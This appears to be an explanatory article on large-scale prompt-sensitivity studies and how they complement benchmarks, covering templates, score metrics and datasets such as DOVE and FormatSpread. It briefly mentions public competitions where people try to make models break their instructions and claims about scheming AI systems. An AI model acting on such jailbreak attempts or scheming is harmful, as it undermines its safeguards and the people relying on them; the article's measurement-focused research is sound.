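# Large-scale studies of how prompts change language model behaviour, and what they add to benchmarks

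## What a prompt study measures and how it differs from a benchmark

A prompt is all the text that a large language model receives before it responds. Changing the prompt can change the response, even when a human reader sees no change in meaning. In a prompt study, researchers write or collect many prompts, give them to one or more models, and measure how accuracy, refusal, compliance or some other behaviour varies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It usually presents each question in only one wording. The two methods often use the same questions and scoring, but they can lead to quite different conclusions about the same model.

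### One question in three wordings

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can say which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and offers four options: A. oxygen, B. carbon dioxide, C. nitrogen, D. helium. The question could reach the model in any of these forms:

1. The word "Question:", then the question and the four options, then the word "Answer:".
2. "Please answer the following question:", then the question and the options, with nothing after them.
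3. "Could you provide a response to the following question:", then the question and the options on one line, then an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D.

The three prompts above follow templates from a set of twelve that Liu and Chu (2026) tried on eleven language models in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. A template is a fixed wording with a gap for different items. The item here is the question about photosynthesis, independent of its wording, and the three prompts are prompt variants of it. A variant is meaning-preserving if it leaves the task and its correct answer unchanged. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's measured behaviour differs between such variants.

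Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, describes the template as a function that turns a raw input and its label into an instruction and an expected response. The expected response is easy to overlook, but it can differ between prompts that ask the same question. In the third form above, a reply of "carbon dioxide" is right but breaks the instruction, while in the first two a scorer would presumably accept it. Whether two prompts pose the same task is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and some of the disagreement about prompt sensitivity depends on that judgement.

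Developers often add a system prompt, text that comes before the user's and gives the model a role or rules. For example, the cybersecurity benchmark CTI-Bench has a system prompt that tells the model it is an expert in cyberthreat intelligence, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) treats this prompt separately from the question template. If a study varies only the user's text, its results strictly apply only to the system prompt it used.

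A run is one response from one model to one prompt, and two runs of the same prompt can differ. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how the software picks. At zero it takes the most probable token, and above zero it makes a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. Outputs can still differ at zero. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes this to hardware factors such as graphics chips working in parallel, and adds that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

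This chance variation gives a floor against which researchers have to judge any effect of wording. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. With altered inputs the figures rose to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7 almost every run gave new text, whatever the researchers did to the prompt. (A distinct output is only a different string of words, and may well contain the same answer.)

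A model that gives consistent answers when a prompt is repeated may still change them when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 select genes from a table of statistical results, with ten runs for each prompt. Repeats of one prompt gave nearly identical lists. Riasat then compared two wordings of a request for the top twenty genes, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, so repetition alone would have made Gemini look as dependable as Claude. Riasat acknowledges that one wording stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so part of Gemini's shift may be a reasonable response to a different instruction. Claude's perfect overlap also does not show that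 its answers were accurate. On a related task with the same table, its list had no gene in common with the reference analysis.

### Why the output can change when the meaning does not

Software splits the prompt into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers. The successive layers of the network transform these lists into hidden states, and the hidden state at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. Changing the tokens generally changes the numbers at every later stage, and nothing in the design guarantees the same results for two prompts that a person would treat as equivalent.

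Often the difference doesn't change the answer. If the correct option, B, has a probability of 0.95, it remains the most likely answer after a modest shift. But if B has a probability of 0.45 and C has 0.40, a shift of about 12% in their ratio is enough to change the answer to C, and the score for that item falls from one to zero.

Liu and Chu put a mathematical limit on the shift. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two meaning-preserving prompts at some layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability of a particular next token y, normally the letter of the correct option. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its slope there, so the change in log-probability is roughly the slope multiplied by the step from h₀ to h₁:

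log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ₕ log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, which gives the bound:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ₕ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The first factor on the right is the length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the token's log-probability changes with small changes in the hidden state. The second is the distance between the hidden states that the two wordings produce. If either factor is close to zero, the two prompts must give the token almost the same probability.

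Liu and Chu measured both factors on 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B, on a set of science questions, the gradient shrank from the early layers to the late ones, but the distance between wordings grew from near zero to about 70, and the product rose. They say language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier brings pictures of the same class closer together through most of its stages. In most of their comparisons, typing errors moved the hidden states further than stray spaces or capitals did, and synonyms moved them least. This may be because a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged.

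While a model processed one wording, they also overwrote its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from the other wording. For Qwen1.5-4B, this reduced the average difference in the correct letter's log-probability from 2.49 to 1.66, 1.06 or 0.73 when they did it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network. If the logarithms are natural, the probability of the correct letter typically differed between wordings by a factor of about 12 without the intervention, and by a factor of about 2 when it was made three quarters of the way through.

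It is unclear how much this explains. A high upper bound allows a large change but doesn't show that one occurs. The linear approximation is accurate only for small steps, so it may not hold at distances of around 70. The intervention is also weaker evidence than it looks, because under almost any theory we would expect copying one prompt's internal state into the other's computation to make the outputs more similar. The models had at most four billion parameters, and the outcome was a single next token. The analysis seems to show why identical behaviour across wordings would be surprising, but not how sensitive a given large model will be.

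*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of prompt sensitivity to underspecified prompts. Many sensitivity studies use minimal templates that state neither the task nor the permitted answers. Pecher and colleagues compared ten such templates with ten that give explicit instructions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.6% with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the minimal templates, against 57.0% and 0.6 points across the explicit ones. But on a news classification task, the explicit templates often did worse. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states could recover the answer about equally well under both kinds of template, and the problem with the minimal templates arose mainly in the final layers. This is compatible with Liu and Chu's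 measurements, because two hidden states can lie far apart and still both contain the answer.

Training models to follow instructions has reduced the need for carefully built examples in the prompt. But according to the review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), models are still sensitive to other factors, such as the requested output format or the tools available.

### Anecdote, benchmark and prompt study

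An anecdote, meaning one prompt run once, can show that a behaviour is possible. Sometimes that is enough, since a single response with working instructions for a weapon proves that the safeguards can fail. But an anecdote doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs or what causes it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares claims about scheming AI systems with the attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Those attempts relied on striking episodes and lacked baselines and control conditions. Confidence in them collapsed after Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers and counted the signs.

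*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes a similar case with language models. Early reports on GPT-4 gave impressive examples of new abilities. Researchers later varied the tasks and found that the model could decode a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding one. It also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with others. Someone who had tried only a shift of 13 could have concluded that the model had a general skill.

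A benchmark tests models on many items, usually with a single prompt template. Researchers can use it to estimate what share of such items a model gets right with that wording, and to compare models. Using many items reduces the effect of luck with particular questions, but not of luck with the template. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which convert text into numerical vectors for search and similar uses, on eleven tasks with about 40 prompts each. Choosing prompts to suit a model could put any of the six in first place, including models that came last with the benchmark's default prompt. The models were small and a single language model wrote all the prompts, so the effect may be less extreme in large chat systems. Still, the result shows that a ranking can depend on the choice of prompt, which few readers of the ranking see.

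A benchmark score can also stay stable while individual answers change. In Sadrieh's experiments on four models, the interaction between the template and the example accounted for 54% of the variability per example, on average. The same wording helps on some questions and hurts on others, so its effects partly cancel in the benchmark score.

A prompt study varies the prompts, and often repeats the runs, so it can show how much behaviour changes with the wording, in which direction, and on which items. Accuracy is only one of the behaviours it can measure. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) changed only the instruction and kept the item, the model, the decoding procedure (the rule for picking tokens) and the output format fixed. In one experiment, models judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Qwen3-4B was about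 as accurate with an instruction that stressed contradiction (86.4%) as with a neutral one (85.8%). But it identified 97.0% of the contradictions, up from 80.7%, and only 77.8% of the entailments, down from 87.4%. A leaderboard that ranked the two prompts by accuracy would show little difference between them. The instructions deliberately differed in emphasis and were not rewordings with the same meaning. Because Kim and colleagues used only one handwritten prompt for each emphasis, they could not separate the effect of the emphasis from that of the exact words.

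A prompt study needs more than size to be informative. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways, then scored responses to all 132,000 prompts, including the originals. They describe the rewrites as semantically equivalent, but some add irrelevant background and others add hedges and conditions, which can change what a good response is. Because each prompt received only one response, the spread in scores among an instruction's eleven versions also combines the effect of wording with chance variation between runs. A smaller study with rewrites that better preserve meaning and several runs of each prompt could measure prompt sensitivity better.

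### Prompt science and prompt engineering

People often vary prompts just to find one that works well for a specific model, task and dataset, usually without trying to find out why it works. Holtzman and Tan call this prompt engineering. They reserve the term prompt science for using inputs to discover and confirm regularities in a model's outputs. Prompt science includes exploratory prompting, in which a researcher tries new prompts to find unexpected behaviour, and prompting studies, which vary prompts in a structured way to test a hypothesis.

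A prompt study, unlike a search for the best prompt, makes a general claim that further tests could show to be false. For example, other researchers can test the claim that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by running new problems with and without the phrase. Finding that one prompt scored highest in a search implies nothing about other prompts. A developer who happens to find a polite prompt with a high score may well keep it and credit the politeness, but when *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) compared polite versions with a baseline, accuracy did not improve for most of the models.

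Critics of prompt research compare it to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. They say that if people try enough prompts, somebody will find one that supports the desired conclusion. Holtzman and Tan reply that this complaint assumes a model has some true performance which the prompt obscures. In their view, a model alone is just a probability distribution, and researchers can only evaluate it in combination with a prompt and a decoding method. They argue that the real fault in most evaluations is that researchers optimise prompts too little.

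It seems right that every score belongs to a combination of model and prompt, but the proposed remedy does not follow from this. A comparison of two models depends on who chose the prompts and how hard they searched, and more searching by interested parties could make that problem worse. Reporting results over a stated set of prompts avoids it, though researchers must then defend their choice of set. Holtzman and Tan are more persuasive on brittleness. Sensitivity to small changes is a nuisance for anyone building a product, but it helps researchers learn which features of the input the behaviour depends on.

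### Where the prompts come from

Researchers get prompts in three main ways. They can generate variants by rule, changing separators, answer labels or the phrasing of the instruction in every combination, as in the DOVE dataset. This produces enormous numbers of prompts with little effort, but most are variants that no user would think to type. Researchers can also write matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the feature being tested. In persuasion experiments, for example, the same request appears with and without an appeal to authority. Matched pairs give the clearest evidence that a feature causes a change in behaviour, but only for the few features researchers thought to test. Finally, they can collect prompts from people, either from records of ordinary use or from public competitions in which participants try to make a model break its instructions. These prompts are closest to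 what a deployed model will receive, but they differ from one another in many ways at once, so when one succeeds and another fails, researchers cannot easily tell which difference was responsible.

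## Choosing the quantity to estimate

Researchers who test a model with many templates get a score for each one. They can report the average, the best, the worst, or the spread of these scores. Each measure may rank a different model first, and which measure matters depends on what the reader wants to do with the model.

### Average, best, worst and combined scores

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, gave formulas for several of these quantities. Let ε(M, T, i) be the score of model M on task T with template i, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let |I| be the number of templates. The average and maximum performance are:

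AvgP = (1/|I|) × Σᵢ ε(M, T, i)

MaxP = maxᵢ ε(M, T, i)

Taking the minimum gives the score with the worst template. The combined performance score (CPS) rewards a high maximum and penalises a large gap between the maximum and the average:

CPS = MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP))

The following table applies the formulas to invented accuracies for three models.

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Average | Best | Worst | Range | CPS |
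|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

Model A has the best single score, B has the highest average and CPS, and C has the highest worst score and the smallest range. A benchmark would rank A first if it used template 1 and last if it used template 4.

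The CPS is harder to interpret than the average and maximum it combines. Suppose a model averages 0.60 over 200 templates and has a maximum of 0.80, which gives a CPS of 0.64. If its accuracy on the best template alone rises to 0.90, the average hardly moves and the CPS falls to 0.63, even though the model got worse on no template. Reporting the average and the maximum separately avoids this problem. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, adopted all three scores and added a minimum. But its minimum is the lowest score that any model gets with a given prompt, so it describes the prompt rather than a model's worst case.

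The maximum and minimum also depend on how many templates researchers try. Adding a template can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so the best of 200 is not comparable with the best of ten. Quantiles are less sensitive to the number of templates. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) estimate the whole distribution of scores over a pool of templates. They suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95% quantile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile for what someone new to prompting might get. The last interpretation assumes that novices write prompts like those at the bottom of the pool, but the method does not test this.

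Running every template on every question would be expensive, so Maia Polo and colleagues run a small share of the combinations and predict the rest. In the basic version, the probability of a correct answer to question j with template i is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ measures how well the template works and βⱼ how hard the question is. On MMLU, this gave accurate quantiles for 100 templates at the cost of about two ordinary single-template evaluations. The formula leaves no room for a template that helps on some questions and hurts on others, which Sadrieh found to be common. That should matter less for a template's average over thousands of questions than for a prediction about one of them.

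### Who needs which quantity

A company that builds one fixed prompt into a product mainly needs to know each model's best score, because its developers will look for a good prompt for whichever model they choose. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend MaxP here. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar argument and reports that optimising the prompt separately for each model changed which models ranked highest. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), structured and automatically optimised prompts raised scores by 6% on average and changed the leaderboard order on five of seven benchmarks.

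Evaluators who want an upper limit on a capability are in a similar position. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends scoring every model by the same criteria but choosing the prompt to suit the purpose. To find an upper limit, evaluators may have to adjust the prompt over successive runs, and they should document each change. To learn how a model will perform in a customer-facing product, they should use prompts that resemble real use.

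A best score is easy to overstate. If developers use 100 questions to pick the top template out of 200, part of its lead is probably luck, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking it on new questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top prompt often changed with the random seed and the number of questions. Choosing by a lower confidence bound, which falls further below the mean when there is less evidence, was safer. *One prompt is not enough* showed with embedding models that developers can unintentionally distort a public leaderboard by reporting the prompt that worked best.

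The average suits developers who release a model for general use, since they can't control what people type. Mizrahi and colleagues think developers should report it as standard when they present a new model. They suggest using the CPS to choose a model that will support many applications, such as a chatbot with several functions, where both peak performance and robustness matter.

The average score across prompts is different from the score of the averaged answer. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), six models gave quality ratings under 58 prompts. For most of the models, the mean of the 58 ratings agreed with a reference standard better than the rating from any single prompt did. Averaging is a good way to get better ratings, but the score of the averaged ratings overstates how well one typical prompt would do.

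People who send a request once and act on the answer may care most about the worst case. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a general set, then corrected them by hand. They scored each response by the estimated probability that it was better than one from GPT-4 Turbo. Of the seven models, Llama-2-70B-chat scored highest on the original wordings (32.2%) and on the worst ones (9.4%), but Gemma-1.1-7B scored highest on the best wordings (62.4%, against Llama's 54.9%) and on average (31.0%, against 29.2%).

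The worst scores are so low partly because Cao and colleagues took the worst wording of each query separately and then averaged over queries. This is a harsher standard than the worst template. Suppose a model answers ten questions in ten wordings and misses a different question with each wording. Every template scores 90%, but the worst wording of each question gives 0%, and the best gives 100%. If each prompt gets only one response, chance failures lower the worst score too. (A similar choice arises over repeated runs of one prompt, where a pass can mean success at least once or every time.)

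### Measuring whether rankings agree

Someone choosing between models may care less about the scores than about whether every template puts the models in the same order. Kendall's W treats each of m templates as a judge that ranks n models. If Rⱼ is the sum of the ranks that model j receives, and R̄ is the mean of these sums, then

W = 12 × Σⱼ (Rⱼ − R̄)² / (m² × (n³ − n))

W is 1 if every template ranks the models the same way and 0 if the models' rank sums are all equal. In the invented example, the rank sums are 10 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C, so the squared deviations from the mean sum to 8 and W is 96/384, or 0.25.

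Kendall's τ measures how similarly two templates rank the models. Without ties, it is the share of model pairs that both templates rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Templates 1 and 4 in the example give reversed rankings, so their τ is −1.

W can mislead when there are few judges (here, templates). For m judges, the average Spearman rank correlation between pairs is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). A W of 0.25 therefore indicates no agreement on average among four templates, as in the example, but an average correlation of about 0.25 among 200.

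This affects how we should read one result from Cao and colleagues, who used the models as judges of the wordings. They report more agreement within the Gemma family (0.55) than among all seven models (0.24), but they tested only two Gemma models. The corresponding average correlations are about 0.10 and 0.11. Their broader conclusion still holds, and is perhaps stronger, because how badly a wording works for one model seems to be a poor guide to how it works for another, even in the same family.

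Mizrahi and colleagues also measure how unusual a benchmark's own template is. Their divergence is the score with the original template minus the model's average over all paraphrases, divided by the standard deviation of its scores across the paraphrases:

Divergence = (ε(M, T, original) − AvgP) / σ

If template 1 were the original in the example, the divergence would be 1.6 for model A and 1.3 for model C. But with template 1, model A scores 30 points above its average and model C only 3, so a divergence means little without the difference in points.

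### The study by Mizrahi and colleagues

Mizrahi and colleagues knew of no earlier rigorous test of whether one template is enough to compare models. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks: ten simple word tasks from the LMentry benchmark, 15 difficult tasks from BIG-bench Hard, and 14 from BIG-bench Lite. They report over 6.5 million instances, each being one model answering one question with one paraphrase. The main experiments used 16 open models and 100 sampled questions per template, but only the 11 largest models were tested on BIG-bench Hard.

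GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 5,000 instruction paraphrases for LMentry and BIG-bench Hard, using three methods. In the first, it reworded the benchmark's instruction. In the second, it described the task and then wrote instructions from the description. The third split the second method into three calls. A member of the team checked every paraphrase and accepted 90% for LMentry and 84% for BIG-bench Hard. A second person checked 375 of them, and both accepted about 86%. For BIG-bench Lite, the study used 7 to 12 human-written instructions per task.

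W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. Mizrahi and colleagues describe agreement as weak on 15 of the 39 tasks and strong on five. The values of W are more useful than these labels, because Mizrahi and colleagues call a W of 0.56 weak, while Cao and colleagues call anything above 0.5 strong.

In 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, at least one pair of templates had a negative τ, meaning the two templates ranked most pairs of models in opposite orders. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp came first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a set of 150 templates contains over 11,000 pairs and the result concerns only the most discordant pair for each task. With 100 questions per template, sampling error alone would produce some reversals. The values of W describe the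 typical case better.

Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the prompt lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average, but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 points. On seven of the ten LMentry tasks, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its own average with the original instructions. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the original instructions beat the estimated average in 72.5% of cases, so the benchmark's own wording often overstated their typical performance. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum performance, at 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15.

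The models are now old. The largest open one had 15 billion parameters, and the newest OpenAI model was GPT-3.5-Turbo. The study scored the BIG-bench tasks by exact string matching, which marks a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected, so some of the apparent sensitivity may come from the scoring.

Later work suggests that the problem persists but is easy to exaggerate. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The standard deviations across prompt variants ranged from under one point to about seven, and the score distributions often overlapped too much to identify the best model. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of models' descriptions of alien life, compared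 six handwritten prompt wordings. The correlation between the model rankings from each pair of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75.

A swap between two nearly tied models counts as a changed ranking, even if it makes no practical difference. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompt variants. Some models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking, but the typical model's score varied by only 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Most of the large moves happened in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close together. Among 58 prompts for quality ratings, the choice of prompt also usually mattered less than the choice of model. On these tasks, changing the prompt seems to rarely put a weak model above a strong one, but it can easily change the order of two models with similar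 scores.

### Which prompts an average should represent

An average over prompts requires a defined population of prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues average over the paraphrases that GPT-3.5-Turbo produced. The method that first describes the task produced more than half of the valid paraphrases for LMentry, but under 30% of those for BIG-bench Hard. These proportions were not based on user behaviour.

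Checking that the paraphrases are valid does not solve this. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing the invalid ones barely changed how their metrics ranked the models (τ between 0.95 and 0.99), and concluded that manual checking may be unnecessary. This suggests that errors in the pool have little effect on the rankings, but a valid paraphrase may still be something nobody would type.

Lior and colleagues define the population more explicitly, as all meaning-preserving variants of the dataset's prompts, and treat every variant as equally likely. They estimate how many random variants are enough to bring the sample mean and variance within 0.01 of the population values with at least 90% probability. This controls sampling error but does not correct for choosing the wrong population.

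If wᵢ is the share of use that takes the form of template i, the average that users experience is

Weighted average = Σᵢ wᵢ × ε(M, T, i), where Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

In the table of invented scores, model B has the highest average when all four templates count equally. If 70% of requests instead resemble template 1 and 10% resemble each of the others, model A averages 0.78, B 0.76 and C 0.65. A then has the highest average, although the models and their answers haven't changed.

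In the usual machine-written pools, the generating model determines these weights. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model paraphrased all but 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, refusing those 31 typically because of explicit content. The result is a large sample of how one model paraphrases under one instruction. Cao and colleagues object to studies that vary only the template, because real users often don't separate the instruction from the material it applies to, so the wording of the whole request can vary.

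In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that unconstrained paraphrases are distributed differently from the prompts users write. They recommend first deciding which users a study is about, then basing the rules for paraphrasing on research into how those people write. They tried changing prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, and rewriting prompts in formal style or African American English. People checked 4,452 of the results and found their quality uneven. Automatic filters matched the human judgements well for formal style, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 91%, but poorly for changes of voice, at 54%.

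These rules only approximate how real users write. Chataigner and colleagues rely on them because privacy restrictions make large samples of real prompts hard to get, though some studies have collected such samples. But their approach lets researchers report results separately for each kind of wording. A reader who knows that most of their users write informally, or in a particular dialect, can then weight the results to match instead of accepting arbitrary equal weights.

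## Generating prompt variants by rule

A researcher can define a population of prompts by writing rules that generate it. The researcher lists the features of a prompt that can vary without changing the task, along with the values each feature can take, and a program builds every combination. Statisticians call this a factorial design. It lets the researcher know exactly how any two prompts differ.

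### Building a grid

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, built a grid on this plan and published more than 250 million responses to it. They took 100 random items from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets, which gave 7,800 items, and varied five features that they call dimensions:

| Dimension | Example values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerator (labels of the options) | capital letters, Roman numerals, Greek letters | 6 |
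| Separator between options | line break, comma, semicolon | 7 |
| Order of the options | original order, correct answer first | 6 |
| Phrasing of the instruction | 13 templates written and checked by hand | 13 |
| Demonstrations | none, five | 2 |

Demonstrations are solved examples placed in the prompt before the item. Prompts that include them are called few-shot, and those without them zero-shot. Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 variants per item, or about 51 million prompts for each model across 7,800 items.

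The full grid can show whether, for example, semicolons do more harm with Roman numerals than with letters. Changing one dimension at a time from a standard prompt would take only 30 prompts per item, but it couldn't show this. The full grid also uses each response in five estimates, one for the prompt's value on each dimension.

The runs took about 5,000 hours on A100 graphics chips, which would cost more than $25,000 at cloud prices, or about a hundredth of a cent per run. The cost per run was low because the models were small. Three were Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, and the other two, OLMo and Mistral, had seven billion each. Habba and colleagues avoided commercial chatbots partly because of the cost and partly because providers may alter a prompt in undisclosed ways before the model receives it. They later added data for Llama 3.3 70B from another study,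 but the findings below come mainly from the small models, and all concern multiple-choice questions.

### What the grid showed

Accuracy varied widely with the prompt. In the most extreme case, OLMo's accuracy ranged from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

Guessing among four options would give a score of about 25%, so ignorance can't explain a score of 1%. The order of the options may explain much of it. One of the six orders puts the correct answer first in every item, so a model that always chose the first option would get all 100 items right with that order and almost none with an order that put the correct answer last. All these variants preserve the meaning of their items, but a range produced this way mainly measures the model's preference for a position. A benchmark that shuffles its options would never produce a score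 near either end of that range.

Chance also widens the range, since each accuracy is measured on only 100 items. If every answer were a coin toss, the accuracies of 6,552 variants would run from about 31% to 69%. Chance has a smaller effect than this in DOVE, because all variants share the same items and some items are easy or hard however they are worded. Still, the lowest and highest of several thousand scores are a poor summary of the effect of a typical change in wording.

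The average differences were smaller. When Habba and colleagues averaged over all the other dimensions, Mistral's accuracy differed by 8 points between phrasings. The best-performing values also varied by model. OLMo did best when Greek letters labelled the options, while Mistral did better with two of the other sets of labels. The benchmark's own wording often produced unusually high scores, as Mizrahi and colleagues had found on other tasks. In 35 of the 57 MMLU subjects, Mistral scored more than one standard deviation above its average with the original prompt.

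Adding five demonstrations consistently narrowed the range of accuracies, but the range stayed above 20 points on every dataset for which Habba and colleagues plotted the comparison. On a few datasets, such as a set of legal questions, the demonstrations made little difference. Demonstrations presumably help by showing the model the expected form of the answer, which a minimal instruction doesn't specify.

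The grid also separates two kinds of error that look the same in a benchmark. A model may miss an item with one wording but get it right with most others, or it may miss every variant. Habba and colleagues propose calling items of the second kind inherently hard for that model. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the variants of a four-option question right, so a model that misses them all must be choosing wrong options very consistently, even when the correct one comes first. The model may have learned something false, or the benchmark's answer key may be wrong, and someone would have to read the items to find out which.

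### Averaging over the other dimensions

To measure the effect of one dimension, researchers marginalise over the others, which means averaging over all their values. For a value d₁ of the first dimension, such as Roman numerals, the marginal accuracy is

Acc(d₁) = Σ Acc(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ) / (|D₂| × … × |Dₙ|)

The sum covers every combination of values for dimensions 2 to n, and |D₂| is the number of values in the second dimension. In DOVE, the marginal accuracy for Roman numerals is the average over 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 1,092 variants. Because every set of labels appears equally often with every separator, order and phrasing, differences in those dimensions can't bias the comparison between sets of labels.

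Marginal accuracies can hide large effects, however. In the following invented grid, the rows are two kinds of label and the columns two separators.

| | Line break | Comma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Numerals | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.68 | |

Accuracy is 20 points higher with letters than with numerals when the separator is a line break, but 16 points lower when it is a comma. Statisticians call this an interaction. The data from a full grid contain it, but a study that reports only the marginal accuracies would show letters ahead by just 2 points on average, which would suggest that the choice hardly matters.

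Habba and colleagues used the data to test how a developer with a limited budget should pick a prompt. They drew random samples of the zero-shot runs and compared four strategies. Independent selection chooses the value with the best marginal accuracy in each dimension and combines them. Linear regression predicts accuracy from the chosen values. The other two strategies are taking the whole prompt with the highest observed accuracy and picking values at random. Independent selection did about as well as regression and better than taking the best observed prompt.

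Independent selection may recommend a combination that isn't in the sample, but more runs support each of its estimates. Suppose a developer spreads 13,104 runs evenly across the 3,276 zero-shot variants. Each complete prompt gets four runs, but each of the 13 phrasings gets 1,008. If every prompt's true accuracy were 50%, about 205 prompts would score four out of four by luck, and the developer would be choosing among them at random. The estimate for each phrasing would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

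Independent selection gains this precision by ignoring interactions between dimensions. In the invented grid, it would choose letters and commas, which together score 0.60, while the best combination scores 0.76. Its success in DOVE therefore suggests that for these models the dimensions affected average accuracy more or less separately, or at least that interactions mattered less than the noise in small samples. With enough data, choosing the best observed prompt must find the best combination, but Habba and colleagues found that this method became reliable only after tens of millions of runs. The complete zero-shot grid for one model has about 26 million.

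### FormatSpread and the 76-point difference

Much of the interest in this kind of study goes back to Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied only the prompt's format: capitals, spacing, punctuation, and the style of labels such as "(A)" or "[A]". A small grammar defined which formats were possible and which counted as equivalent. It excluded unnatural layouts, such as a line break after each label when the fields share a line. When the labels changed, they automatically changed the instruction to match.

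The tool, FormatSpread, estimates the spread, meaning the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. Running every format on every item would waste most of the budget on formats in the middle, so the tool uses a method called Thompson sampling:

1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its accuracy, based on the successes and failures so far.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution and pick the format with the highest draw.
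3. Run that format on a small batch of new items and update its distribution.
4. When half the budget is gone, switch to picking the lowest draw, to find the worst format.

Formats with little data have wide distributions, so they still get occasional runs, but most runs go to formats that might be the best or the worst.

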